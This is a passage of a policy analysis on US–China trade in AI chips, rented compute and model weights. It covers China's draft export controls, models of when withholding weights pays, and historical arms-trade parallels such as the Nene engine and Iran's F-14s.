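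The models have spread widely. Jin and colleagues found that developers in both countries adopted the main open model families at similar rates just after release, but that growth levelled off sooner among American developers.

American users receive capable models this way, but not the best. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in V8, a component of web browsers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to cross, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their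 full ability, so ordinary customers would have found the gap smaller.

### The American debate over open release

American companies disagree about how far governments should restrict the open release of model weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reviews their positions. Anthropic wants requirements that become stricter as models become more capable. OpenAI told the Senate in 2023 that it supported licensing or registration for the most capable models. In 2025, however, it published the weights of two models, after testing what they could do if someone retrained them to cause harm. Meta argues that businesses want to control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier, and says its largest Llama model costs about half as much to run as a comparable OpenAI model. Nvidia, which sells the chips that users of open models need, argues that American leadership depends partly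 on widely used open models.

Their arguments are mostly about American releases. Restricting Chinese weights would be harder, because many copies are already on American computers. A ban might influence companies and government agencies that care about procurement rules, but would do little to stop criminals. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. A hosted service could have closed the hackers' accounts, but nobody can cut them off from a model they run themselves.

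### China's Announcement 48

China may be the first of the two to put a general restriction on its own open releases. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026)). The catalogue has existed since 2001, and ChinaTalk notes that recent additions have mostly been processing and manufacturing methods for rare earths, magnets and batteries, where China dominates world production.

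The draft would prohibit exports of six AI technologies and require licences for the other 17. The prohibitions include AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of these tests:

- **Computation.** Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- **Size.** The model has at least two trillion parameters, another name for its weights.
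- **Rank.** The model is among the world's top ten at the time of export.

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the threshold of 10^26 training operations. The largest took about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. The size test matters more at present, because four Chinese models exceed it, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Developers with few chips often build very large models that use only a small part of the network for each answer, so their models can exceed a limit on size without reaching one on training computation. A developer could avoid the size test by stopping just short of two trillion parameters, but Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion, according to The Straits Times.

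The rank test is the vaguest and may be the broadest. A model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it receives worldwide. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and published rankings often disagree.

The licence requirement covers the finished weights, important intermediate versions, source code, the model's architecture, and methods for training or running it efficiently. A separate entry covers models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", even if the data never leaves China. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists the exceptions. One is for models in which such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training material, if the developer meets several other conditions.

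How the model reaches a foreign customer also matters. The ministry set this out in a published interview, MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026):

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft | What the users hold |
|---|---|---|
| API, website or app | No licence | Answers |
| Lightweight version on the user's device | No licence | A reduced model |
| Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic | Answers |
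| Customer's own servers | Licence | The weights |
| New open release | Automatic licence | The weights |
| Weights already public | No licence | The weights |

The ministry says companies will receive an automatic licence almost as soon as they apply, which would leave most open releases unaffected. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) quotes an analyst who finds it unclear how the licensing will work in practice. The exemption for public weights gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

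Companies already have to register exports of all the listed technologies. The requirement applies to sales, licences and foreign takeovers of the technology's owner, including transfers under way on 16 October. ChinaTalk found no such interim register in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing wants the information before it decides what to license. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release.

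State media announced within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the steps needed for open release and overseas use. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this approval, although registration is not a licence. MiniMax said its registration covered only some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The episode shows that registration can be quick, but it gives little evidence of how strict licensing would be.

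The consultation closed on 15 November, and by early December the ministries had not issued a final list. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still treats the changes as a proposal. Without waiting for the final list, Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions, and Alibaba's choice to keep its new weights private, with the draft. The timing fits, although Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep the weights private, because it could then sell access to the model.

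On 26 November, etnet's *《中國要聞》服務貿易發展「十五五」規劃發布* reported on a services-trade plan from eight Chinese government departments. The plan encourages companies to sell AI services abroad while preventing technology from leaving the country. The draft similarly favors APIs over copies.

A licence requirement would let Beijing make future releases conditional on American behaviour, as it has done with magnets. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it could stop the flow of open models, though it is not doing so. The threat would work slowly. Some factories ran short of magnets within weeks, but an American company that lost access to new Qwen models could keep using the old ones while it looked for a replacement.

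### American controls on weights and access

China's threshold of 10^26 operations comes from American policy. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule used it to decide which model weights needed an export licence. The rule exempted open models, because a licence would achieve little once anyone could download the weights. Companies never had to comply with the rule, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

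The government next intervened on 12 June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, and cite a legal summary saying that the department authorised release to specific trusted partners. The department reportedly acted because Anthropic's most advanced model could find serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It had revoked the order by 6 July, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from a Shenzhen government agency.

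The Chinese draft would require licenses for copies of a model but leave online services unrestricted, while the American order stopped an online service whose weights had never left the developer's servers. If the aim is to avoid irreversible mistakes, the Chinese approach makes more sense, because a government can end API access later but can never recall a copy. But if the danger is that a user will ask the model to find a flaw in a power company's software, a government might reasonably restrict the service as well, since API access is enough to cause that harm.

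The quick reversal is also relevant to bargaining. Washington could restore access within weeks because Anthropic still held the weights, so it had given up nothing by waiting. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the June order would have been useless.

### How do distillation and theft weaken a bargain?

A state will not offer much for a model if it can get most of its abilities without permission. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai). OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's design and denies that distillation was responsible.

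Distillation probably helps with some releases more than others. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking it would soon affect Chinese developers' intermediate releases, which depend on later stages of training. Restricting overseas compute would do more to hold back new flagship models, which need very large initial training runs. Distillation can therefore replace part of what a foreign model's weights would provide, but developers still need their own compute.

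Unauthorised copying raises P, the payoff without cooperation in the compliance condition. If it raises P from 1 to 1.3 in the example of a model whose value halves every year, the longest tolerable lag falls from 1.6 quarters to 0.8, or about ten weeks. A government that wants to bargain over weights therefore has to protect the models it hasn't yet agreed to share. Better security at the supplier's laboratories and quicker detection of distillation would both lower P.

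Copying also makes violations harder to prove. If a rival's military produces a system that resembles the supplier's model, the rival might have misused the copy it received, distilled the model through an API, stolen a different copy or developed the system independently. Punishing an honest recipient for someone else's theft could end a deal that both states wanted to keep.

Stopping any single route may achieve little. In Commey's model, each route has a constant rate of success, and the rates of routes pursued at the same time are added together. If independent development would take two years on average, distillation two years and theft four, a state that tries all three at once will succeed in about ten months on average. Eliminating theft would delay success by only two or three months.

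### When is it worth withholding weights?

Commey uses this reasoning to compare four policies for an AI model useful for both attack and defence. The developer can keep the model behind controlled access, give selected defenders an early copy and publish it later, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who can look for substitutes if the developer withholds the weights, from casual attackers, who mostly use whatever is freely available. The defenders are many scattered software maintainers and organisations.

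Withholding model weights delays each group by the time it needs to find a substitute. The baseline assumes that this takes sophisticated attackers 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. One year after the decision, 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack the capability, so publication would give it to a larger share of defenders. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than sophisticated attackers do. Casual attackers rarely find a substitute, so publication gives them nearly the full benefit of the capability.

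In a simplified version, harm rises in proportion to what attackers can do and falls in proportion to what defenders can do. Let λ be the yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, so that 1/λ is the average wait in years, and let ρ be the yearly discount rate. Let θ be the net cost of publication if those attackers could never find a substitute, as a fraction of the total harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. Publication is then better than control when λ exceeds

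**λ\* = ρθ/(1 − θ).**

Commey sets ρ at 0.35. If θ is 0.6, λ\* is about 0.53, so publication is better when sophisticated attackers would find a substitute in less than 1.9 years on average. If θ is 0.8, publication is better only when they would find one in less than nine months on average. If θ is 1 or more, because casual misuse or the cost of irreversibility is very high, control is better however quickly they would find a substitute.

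Giving selected defenders an early copy of a model helps only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders have about a 70% chance of doing so in a one-year window. With slower defenders and much faster attackers, the chance falls to 11%, and lengthening the window barely helps.

Commey then ran a fuller version, in which a large gap between attack and defence does disproportionate harm, with 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

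| Policy | Share of cases in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Selected defenders first, then publication | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

The shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases with a narrow range and 32.3% with a wide one. Its share rises with the severity of casual misuse, from 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38.2% in the highest. Safeguards often help even though experts can remove them, because they discourage casual attackers.

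For rival states, the most relevant case is one in which the adversary already has an adequate substitute. The United States and China both have strong developers, so each is more likely to have a substitute than a small country or a criminal group. Withholding weights does nothing to limit an adversary that has one, but it still deprives defenders of the weights. In this case, with Commey's baseline penalty for irreversibility, publication with safeguards is better if its yearly benefits exceed the added yearly misuse by at least 0.13 units.

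The case is weaker for the best models. Commey treats access as all or nothing, which implies that a state with an adequate model gains nothing from a better one, but a rival six months behind could gain a lot from the leader's newest weights. The calculation measures total social welfare and does not count a rival's relative gain as a loss. It also assumes that groups find substitutes independently, whereas a single leak could supply many of them at once.

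### Can API access replace a copy?

For many civilian uses, API access gives foreign customers most of what they want, and their main lasting gain is what they learn through distillation. If that gain is worth a quarter as much as a copy of the weights, and also halves in value every year, the longest tolerable lag in the example rises from 1.6 quarters to 5.5. API access loses this advantage if distillation captures nearly all of the weights' value.

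API access is less suitable for customers with secrets. An American hospital can run Qwen on its own computers without sending patient records to Alibaba, but it would have to send them if it used Alibaba's API. A defence ministry could hardly accept this from a rival, which could learn a good deal from the ministry's requests even if it kept every promise. The recipient will therefore keep its most sensitive uses off the service to protect itself, which limits those uses without any inspection.

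API customers also have to accept that the supplier may cut off access, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Users of downloaded Chinese weights could keep using them. A supplier that wants a rival to choose its API over downloaded weights has to offer a better model and convince the rival that it will not cut off access over an unrelated dispute.

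## How does this differ from trade in conventional military goods?

Buyers of weapons worried about losing their supplier long before buyers of AI did. An air force that buys fighter jets abroad will need spare parts and missiles from the same country for decades, so it risks that country refusing to sell them later. The seller takes a risk too, because its own forces may one day have to fight those jets. Economists and political scientists have studied both risks, and much of their work applies to AI. But most of the economic theory concerns goods with an obvious military purpose and buyers who are not the seller's main rival.

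### Profit and security in the arms trade

*The arms trade and arms control* (Levine and Smith, 1995) models a market in which a few suppliers sell weapons to many buyers. Each supplier cares about its profit and about how the sale affects its own security. Buyers want to be strong compared with their neighbours, so a sale to one makes the others want more weapons. In an earlier model, from *The economics of the international arms trade* (Levine, Sen and Smith, 1993), weapons accumulate and a buyer's behaviour depends on its stock, so a supplier has to consider how a sale today will affect what the buyer does later. A buyer that looks ahead has to judge whether the supplier would carry out a threatened embargo or keep a promise to resupply.

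Competition makes this security externality hard to control. If France refuses to sell jets and Britain sells them instead, France loses the profit and is no safer. Suppliers that act separately therefore tend to sell more than is best for them as a group. Levine and Smith ask whether a cartel could solve this by taxing arms exports and giving the proceeds to the buyers. The tax makes weapons more expensive, so each buyer acquires fewer, but the payments compensate it, and its neighbours also have fewer.

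The 25% American charge on H200 exports resembles only half of this scheme, since the United States keeps the money. Giving it to China would make little sense because the United States is worried about China itself, whereas the buyers in the 1995 model are mainly a danger to one another.

Western governments formed a group of suppliers during the Cold War to withhold goods, not to tax them. Through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which lasted from about 1950 until 1994, the United States and its allies agreed on lists of weapons and advanced civilian technology to keep from the Soviet Union and other communist countries. This required members to trust one another, but not the Soviet Union. American chip controls need similar help today from the countries that make lithography machines, memory and advanced processors.

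How much one supplier can achieve by holding back depends on what makes the good dangerous. García-Alonso and Hartley (1999), in *Export Controls, Market Structure and International Coordination*, distinguish goods whose harm depends on the total quantity sold from goods whose harm depends only on the best item sold. Take two suppliers that each earn 4 if both withhold their best product and 5 if both export it. If only one exports it, that supplier earns 7 and the other earns 2. Suppose also that both suffer the same harm once the product reaches buyers, whether one or both have sold it. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

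| What a supplier does | Payoff if the harm is 2 | Payoff if the harm is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds, as does the other | 4 | 4 |
| Exports alone | 5 | 3 |
| Withholds while the other exports | 0 | −2 |
| Exports, as does the other | 3 | 1 |

If the harm is 2, the suppliers face a prisoner's dilemma and both export. If the harm is 4, each prefers to withhold as long as the other does, so reassurance that the other will withhold may be enough. But once one supplier has sold the product, the other gains nothing by withholding. This changes if the harm adds up, so that two sellers do twice the damage of one. If each seller then causes a harm of 4, each supplier does better by withholding, whatever the other does.

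García-Alonso and Hartley thought that quality mattered more than quantity for powerful computers, because many machines that can't simulate a nuclear test don't replace one that can. This is less true of AI chips, since many weaker chips can do much of the work of better ones. If the United States withholds chips, China has less compute even if another supplier sells it some. Model weights are closer to the powerful computers of 1999. Once one developer has published a very capable model, others achieve much less by withholding similar ones.

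### When controls create a competitor

Withholding goods can also lead the buyer to make its own. *Arms Export Controls and Proliferation* (Levine and Smith, 2000) accepts that controls can calm regional arms races but shows that they can also increase a buyer's incentive to invest in weapons production. *Arms export controls and emerging domestic producers* (Levine, Mouzakis and Smith, 2000) explains that an embargo raises the effective price of imports, which makes domestic production more attractive. García-Alonso and Hartley give Israel and South Africa as examples of countries that developed their own arms industries.

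The 2000 model treats this investment as irreversible and made under uncertainty, which affects when a buyer should make it. Suppose a domestic industry costs 10 to build and is worth 2 a year while foreign controls last. The buyer values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, and will learn next year whether the supplier will permanently drop or permanently keep the controls. Building now has a positive expected value if the chance that the controls will stay is above 44%. But if the buyer can wait a year to find out, it should build now only if that chance is above 89%.

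Doubt about whether controls will last may delay a rival's efforts to build its own industry, but only if the rival thinks that waiting will settle the question. After the American reversals over the H20 in 2025, Beijing had little reason to believe that any relaxation was permanent. A supplier that is willing to sell but unreliable can still encourage a buyer to build its own industry. Once Huawei has more factories and experienced customers, it will keep them even if the controls are dropped.

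### Trading with the enemy during a war

Governments sometimes keep trading with each other even after they start fighting. Grinberg (2025), in *Trade in War*, explains which goods they allow. A government permits trade in a good if the enemy would need longer than the expected length of the war to convert it into military strength, or if losing the trade would damage the government's own economy more than it is willing to accept to win. It bans all other goods. If the enemy needs ten months to convert a good, selling it seems safe in a war that should last six months but not in one that may last two years.

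Conversion time is how long it takes for a sale to help the enemy's forces. Gunpowder is useful as soon as it arrives, but if the enemy imports raw gems, it has to make jewellery, sell it, collect taxes on the business and then buy weapons with the money.

Britain's policy in the First World War fits this theory fairly well. The government prepared for a short war and banned direct trade with Germany, but it let many goods reach Germany through neutral countries. For the first six months, these included hemp, flax and tallow. Britain added food and many metals to the banned list in early 1915, once trench warfare had ended hopes of a quick victory. It also gave merchants licences to import German dyes and hosiery needles, which its textile industry needed. It did not end all trade with its enemies until 1 October 1918, six weeks before the armistice.

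Britain also banned goods roughly in order of conversion time, shortest first. It stopped exports of military saddles when the war began, leather for making them in October 1914, and harness-making machines only in December 1917. On average, it took about nine months to ban a finished good, a year to ban an intermediate good and a year and a half to ban a raw material.

This evidence is limited because Grinberg could not measure how long Germany needed to convert each product and used the product's stage of manufacture instead. A government that simply banned the most obviously military goods first would also have produced a similar pattern. Britain allowed exports of machine guns until February 1915 because experts thought they were useful only in a war of attrition. The rule can explain what a government thought was safe even when it was wrong.

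Germany made a similar bet in 1917. It dominated world production of dyes, which its enemies used for military cloth and for painting vehicles and ships. Some dyes were also useful for making explosives. Germany banned dye exports to its enemies early in the war, although domestic customers bought only 10 to 15% of its output. By December 1916 it badly needed foreign currency, and Russia was offering extremely high prices.

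German commanders then expected unrestricted submarine warfare to win the war within six months, which would leave the enemy little time to benefit from the dyes. The finance minister wanted to sell them as fast as possible. Grinberg reports that Germany had agreed to sell directly to Russia by the end of February 1917, and that by that summer it was also selling in Switzerland to buyers from the other Allied countries. Germany had followed its rule but badly misjudged the length of the war, which lasted until November 1918.

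Promises about civilian use may not be enough. In November 1914, Sweden asked Germany for the chemicals used to make dyes and promised not to send them, or anything made from them, to Britain. German officials expected Sweden to keep the promise but still refused, because the imports would free Sweden's own chemicals for sale to Britain. The same thing can happen with chips. If Alibaba uses American chips for online shopping, inspectors would find no violation, but more Huawei chips may be available to the Chinese army.

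### Who keeps the gains?

British jet engines and American fighters show how differently buyers can fare after the sales stop. Britain allowed Rolls-Royce to sell the Soviet Union ten Nene engines in September 1946 and another 15 in March 1947, according to Hansard (1948), the record of debates in Parliament. The minister responsible said none was on the secret list. Soviet engineers took the Nene apart and copied it for a new fighter, the MiG-15, according to the RAF Museum's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-15bis*. The prototype flew on 30 December 1947, 15 months after Britain approved the first sale.

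The MiG-15 later fought Western aircraft in the Korean War, where it could climb faster and fly higher than any Allied jet. In 1951 the MP Fitzroy Maclean called the sale "a blunder of the first order" (Hansard, 1951). Britain had long since stopped selling the engines by then, but the Soviet Union no longer needed to buy them. Museo dell'Aviazione's *MiG-15 UTI "Midget"* notes that the designers also used German research, so the sale probably sped up the aircraft's development rather than making it possible.

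Iran remained much more dependent on its supplier. Under the Shah, an American ally, it received 79 F-14 fighters from 1976. The United States stopped supplying spare parts after the 1979 revolution. Iran took parts from some aircraft to keep others flying and bought more on the black market, according to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*. About 40% of the F-14s were ready to fly in September 1980. By September 1984, only 10 to 15 of the remaining 70 (14 to 21%) were.

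The rest of the air force was in similar condition. CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* estimated that only 61 to 77 of about 450 prewar fighters appeared operational at the end of 1983. The lack of spare parts was one of several causes. In May 1980, before the war with Iraq began, CIA's *Iran: Decline in Air Force Capability* had already attributed the decline to a purge of pilots, less training and poor maintenance. The war then destroyed some aircraft and wore out others.

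The cutoff weakened Iran but did not make its remaining jets useless. Iran claimed that its F-14s shot down at least 160 Iraqi aircraft, 55 of them confirmed, and about ten F-14s were reportedly still operational when a new war began in 2026. Losing access to parts also did not make Iran a cooperative partner. A supplier may be able to reduce a buyer's military capability without gaining much control over its behavior.

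### Weapons, chips, rented compute and weights compared

Conventional weapons differ from AI goods in what the seller can see, what the buyer keeps and how the buyer can use it:

| | Conventional weapons | AI chips | Rented compute | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is military use visible?** | Usually | The chips are, but their use is not | Only partly, from the provider's records | Hardly at all |
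| **Conversion time** | Almost none, apart from training crews | Minutes for installed chips, months for a new cluster | Minutes | Hours to run a model, longer to adapt it |
| **Dependence after the sale** | High for parts and ammunition | Moderate, mainly for newer chips | Very high | Low, mainly for newer models |
| **Copying** | Takes years or months, and factories | Very hard without advanced factories | The buyer can copy models it trains | Immediate and almost free |
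| **Civilian value** | Usually low | High | High | High |
| **Does it speed up the next advance?** | Mainly if the buyer learns to copy it | Yes, by allowing more research | Yes, while access lasts | Yes, since the buyer can build on the model |

When a government sells a fighter jet, it expects an air force to use it, so it can consider most of the security risk, which may be large, before agreeing to the sale. Some risks may still be hidden, such as resale or copying, but the seller does not have to find out whether the jet has a military use. With chips, the seller may approve a civilian use and never learn that the buyer later switched to a military one.

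How closely an AI good resembles the Nene depends on how hard it is to copy. Soviet engineers could reproduce the engine because they had the factories and skills to make something similar. An AI chip is much harder to reproduce, because taking one apart does not provide the machines or materials needed to make it. The buyer therefore depends on the supplier for more chips, as Iran depended on the United States for parts. Model weights are easier to reproduce than the Nene was, because the recipient only has to copy a file.

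The civilian uses of AI chips both help and hinder enforcement of a trade agreement. A state that uses imported chips in hospitals, shops and laboratories has more to lose if deliveries stop, so it has more reason to comply. But those uses also make military work easier to hide. Concealment is less of a problem with weapons because their military purpose is usually obvious, though a weapons agreement also offers fewer civilian benefits to encourage compliance.

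Some rivals have nevertheless traded weapons. In the 1990s China bought 97% of its advanced arms from Russia, with which it had sometimes been in conflict. Issues in Science and Technology's *An Economic Strategy to Control Arms Proliferation* attributes Russia's willingness to sell mainly to the desperate finances of its arms industry, although some Russian officials also wanted China as a partner against the United States and Japan. Arms makers have very high fixed costs, so exports can keep a factory open and pay for the next design. Nvidia does not depend on China in this way because it has more orders than it can fill.

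Arms exports can also speed up the next advance in weapons by alarming the seller. The same essay says European companies needed to export new fighters to cover their costs, and supporters of the American F-22 cited those possible exports to argue for a better American aircraft. The United States had helped its allies develop advanced weapons and then had to consider facing similar weapons in other countries' hands. The essay describes this as the United States being in an indirect arms race with itself.

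AI transfers may also speed up the buyer's research, because a data centre can run the experiments that lead to better models, which can then help with further research. Owning jets does little to help a country design better ones. The buyer's gain from an AI transfer may therefore grow after cooperation ends, whereas the value of Iran's aircraft declined.

This greatly affects the compliance condition. Suppose the textbook payoffs apply, with d = 0.9 per quarter and a lasting gain of 1 when cooperation ends. If the gain halves every three and a half years, roughly the rate at which the share of operational F-14s fell between 1980 and 1984, the longest tolerable detection lag is 4.8 quarters. The limit is 3.8 quarters if the gain stays the same and 0.8 quarters, or about ten weeks, if it grows by 5% a quarter. The last figure is an extreme case, because no advantage grows this way forever.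 It still shows why a government might accept slow detection in an arms deal but not in a deal that strengthens its rival's AI research.

### Does the wartime rule work in peacetime?

Grinberg's rule compares the time a rival needs to turn trade into military power with the expected length of a war. If a government instead used the length of the rivalry, which might be 20 years, almost every good would count as dangerous. Steel becomes ships within a few years, and profits from toys can eventually pay for missiles. The government would then allow only trade that it could not do without.

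Grinberg's theory covers only wartime. In peacetime, companies and other domestic groups have much more influence on trade policy, and a government has time to respond to a rival's gains. The political scientist James Morrow argued that a state that gains less from trade than its rival can usually preserve the military balance by spending more on its own forces. On this view, trade becomes dangerous mainly when one side gains far more than the other or can secretly convert its gains into military strength.

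A better peacetime rule would therefore compare how long the rival needs to convert the goods to military use with how long the seller needs to notice and respond. If a rival needs three years to turn imported steel into warships, and the seller can see the shipyards and respond within two, the sale may be safe even if the rivalry lasts for decades. But if the rival can switch installed chips to military work in an afternoon and hide this for a year, the seller has no comparable warning.

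After switching a chip to military work, however, armed forces still have to test a model, connect it to other equipment and teach people to use it before they gain military strength. This may take years for a weapon that has to work in battle, but much less time for analysing satellite photographs. A government will exaggerate some risks if it treats every chip as immediately useful in war, and will miss others if it looks only at new weapons.

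How long the good stays useful also matters. If a chip's value halves every 1.43 years, in line with past improvements in chip speed, it keeps 96% of its value after one month but only 38% after two years. A buyer that is slow to convert imported chips to military use therefore loses much of their value. Delay doesn't have this effect on a magnet, which works as well in two years as it does today.

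Grinberg's concern for the seller's own economy is still useful in peacetime. Losing Chinese magnets would hurt the United States, because American factories cannot easily replace them. It would lose much less revenue by stopping H200 sales. A government that followed this reasoning would keep buying magnets while refusing to sell the chips, which is roughly what many American critics of the H200 policy want. But China can refuse to supply magnets on those terms.

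*Arming in the Global Economy* (2019) models countries that compete for productive resources and finds that trade between two adversaries reduces each one's incentive to arm, because arming changes the prices at which they trade. This is a reason not to treat every gain to a rival as a loss. But the model covers trade in ordinary goods, and its result may not hold when the imported good itself improves the rival's weapons or intelligence.

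Grinberg expects that a war between the United States and China would probably be short and limited because both have nuclear weapons, and that a good deal of trade might continue. For AI, goods already transferred would matter more than new sales, because installed chips and copied models could be used immediately, while a new cluster might not be ready before the war ended. The supplier could cut off rented compute on the first day, but a rule that took effect only when war began would come too late for chips and weights already transferred.

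### Are chips more like weapons or commercial goods?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He expects data centres to run AI systems that can do the work of many highly skilled people. If he is right, a state with many more chips could gain an advantage in research, espionage and war even if most of those chips were used for civilian work.

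Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, treats chips as commercial products and argues that the United States loses if Nvidia gives up the Chinese market. Most AI chips run ordinary services for companies and their customers. Governments also allow trade in many goods that soldiers use, such as lorries and telephones. Huang and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both have business interests in the question, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

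Comparing AI chips to nuclear weapons gets the scale wrong, because one nuclear weapon can destroy a city and no single chip can do anything comparable. Most of the strategic value of chips comes from having large numbers of them, although a few may be enough for a narrow task such as analysing satellite images. Unlike nuclear weapons, chips also have civilian customers, so refusing to sell them can deprive hospitals and shops of computing power they use.

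A uranium enrichment plant is a closer comparison, because it has both civilian and military uses. But Vaynman and Volpe's classification implies that inspecting such a plant reveals far less about the rest of the country than inspecting the use of AI would.

Chips also differ from ordinary commercial goods such as lorries, because compute can help a rival develop better AI and use it across its economy and armed forces. The disagreement depends mostly on how soon more compute will produce a decisive military advantage. If Amodei is right that this will happen soon, even civilian sales are dangerous. If it takes decades, or if other limits matter more than compute, chips will be more like earlier computers, which governments restricted only above certain levels of performance.

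### When weapons contain the same technology

Modern weapons do not fully match the first column of the comparison, because many contain chips and software, and some use civilian parts. García-Alonso and Hartley point out that a helicopter can carry airline passengers or soldiers, and that new technology now moves from civilian companies to armed forces as well as the reverse. Issues in Science and Technology describes how East Asian countries used arms purchases to build up their aerospace industries and often mixed civilian and military programmes. Checking what a buyer does with a helicopter or an aircraft factory can therefore be as difficult as checking some uses of chips.

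Arms exporters also sell less capable versions of their products, much as Nvidia designed the H20 for China. According to García-Alonso and Hartley, a government might allow the export of a combat aircraft without its latest radar, electronics or stealth features. Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues model this in *Military Procurement, Industry Structure and Regional Conflict* by letting exporters set a maximum quality for foreign buyers. In their model, military strength depends on the quality and quantity of weapons, so a buyer can partly make up for worse equipment by acquiring more of it. Chip buyers can do the same when a government limits the quality of each chip.

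A supplier can also have more leverage over some parts of a weapon than others. A state that imports autonomous drones may receive airframes, AI chips and a trained model. If the supplier later stops selling batteries and rotors, the drones may gradually stop flying, as Iran's F-14s did. But if the buyer has copied the model, it can install the copy in other drones.

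## What terms could make a bargain last?

A supplier that can stop sending batteries keeps some hold over a buyer's drones. Well-designed terms might give it a similar hold over chips and computing time. In the compliance condition, a state keeps its side of a bargain when d^k ≥ (T − C)/(T − P − A). The terms can therefore help by shortening the detection lag k, reducing the lasting gain A or the temptation T, making compliance (C) more valuable, or making a breakdown (P) more painful. Six designs attempt this in different ways:

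| Design | What each side gives | How a breach comes to light | What happens then | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older chips | Superseded chips, for money and a promise of civilian use | Location checks, informants | No newer chips | Lowers A for frontier training |
| Instalments | Small batches, for proof that the buyer used the last one as agreed | Inspection before each batch | The next batch stays with the seller | Lowers A |
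| Compute for safety rules | Compute or model access, for regulation of AI developers | Inspections, peer review, intelligence | Expulsion and loss of access | Raises C |
| Chips for certified states | The newest chips, for certified safety rules | Chip registry, random audits | Imports stop, and installed chips may too | Shortens k, may lower A |
| Limits on training | Both sides give up large training runs | Monitored data centres, inspections, intelligence | Sanctions, then disruption | Shortens k, lowers P |
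| Shared safety research | Both sides contribute methods | Outside review of the work | Sharing stops | Keeps A small, shortens k in other deals |

### Selling older chips

In November 2026 President Trump suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in "two years or three years", once something better had replaced them. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* quotes him calling the chips sold so far "semi-obsolete". The United States has already accepted a gap of about this size with the H200, which has 26% of the total processing performance of Blackwell's flagship, the B300. A new chip falls roughly that far behind the best one in three years.

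Selling older chips helps enforcement only because they have less working life left. They are also less useful, but if age reduces every benefit in the same proportion, the fraction in the compliance condition stays the same, as it does for a smaller sale. Suppose that a cheater keeps a gain of 2 per quarter until its chips are too old to train frontier models, with the other textbook payoffs and d = 0.9. The longest tolerable lag is 1.6 quarters if the chips have their full four years left when the seller finds out, and 4.8 quarters if they have one year left. Old chips may remain useful for much longer in less demanding military work, such as analysing satellite images, so the advantage mostly disappears for that work.

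A standing rule that released each generation after a fixed delay would also let the buyer expect better chips over time. Repeated sales of the same ageing H200 give the buyer less reason to keep to the bargain, because each delivery adds less to what it already has. Trump's remark falls well short of such a rule. He attached no conditions to it, and his term ends in January 2029, before the three years are up. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill that Congress was negotiating in November, would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. The rule would also work only if China wanted the chips. Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had approved, and it has even less reason to risk dependence for chips that an American president calls obsolete.

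### Small instalments

A seller can also divide a large sale into small batches and release each one only after checking how the buyer used the last. Suppose that chips stay useful for four years and then become worthless. A cheater with a full stock keeps a gain of 2 per quarter, which shrinks as its chips expire. With the same textbook payoffs, the longest tolerable lag depends on the delivery schedule:

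| Delivery schedule | Longest tolerable lag, in quarters |
|---|---|
| Four years' supply at once, every four years | 1.6 |
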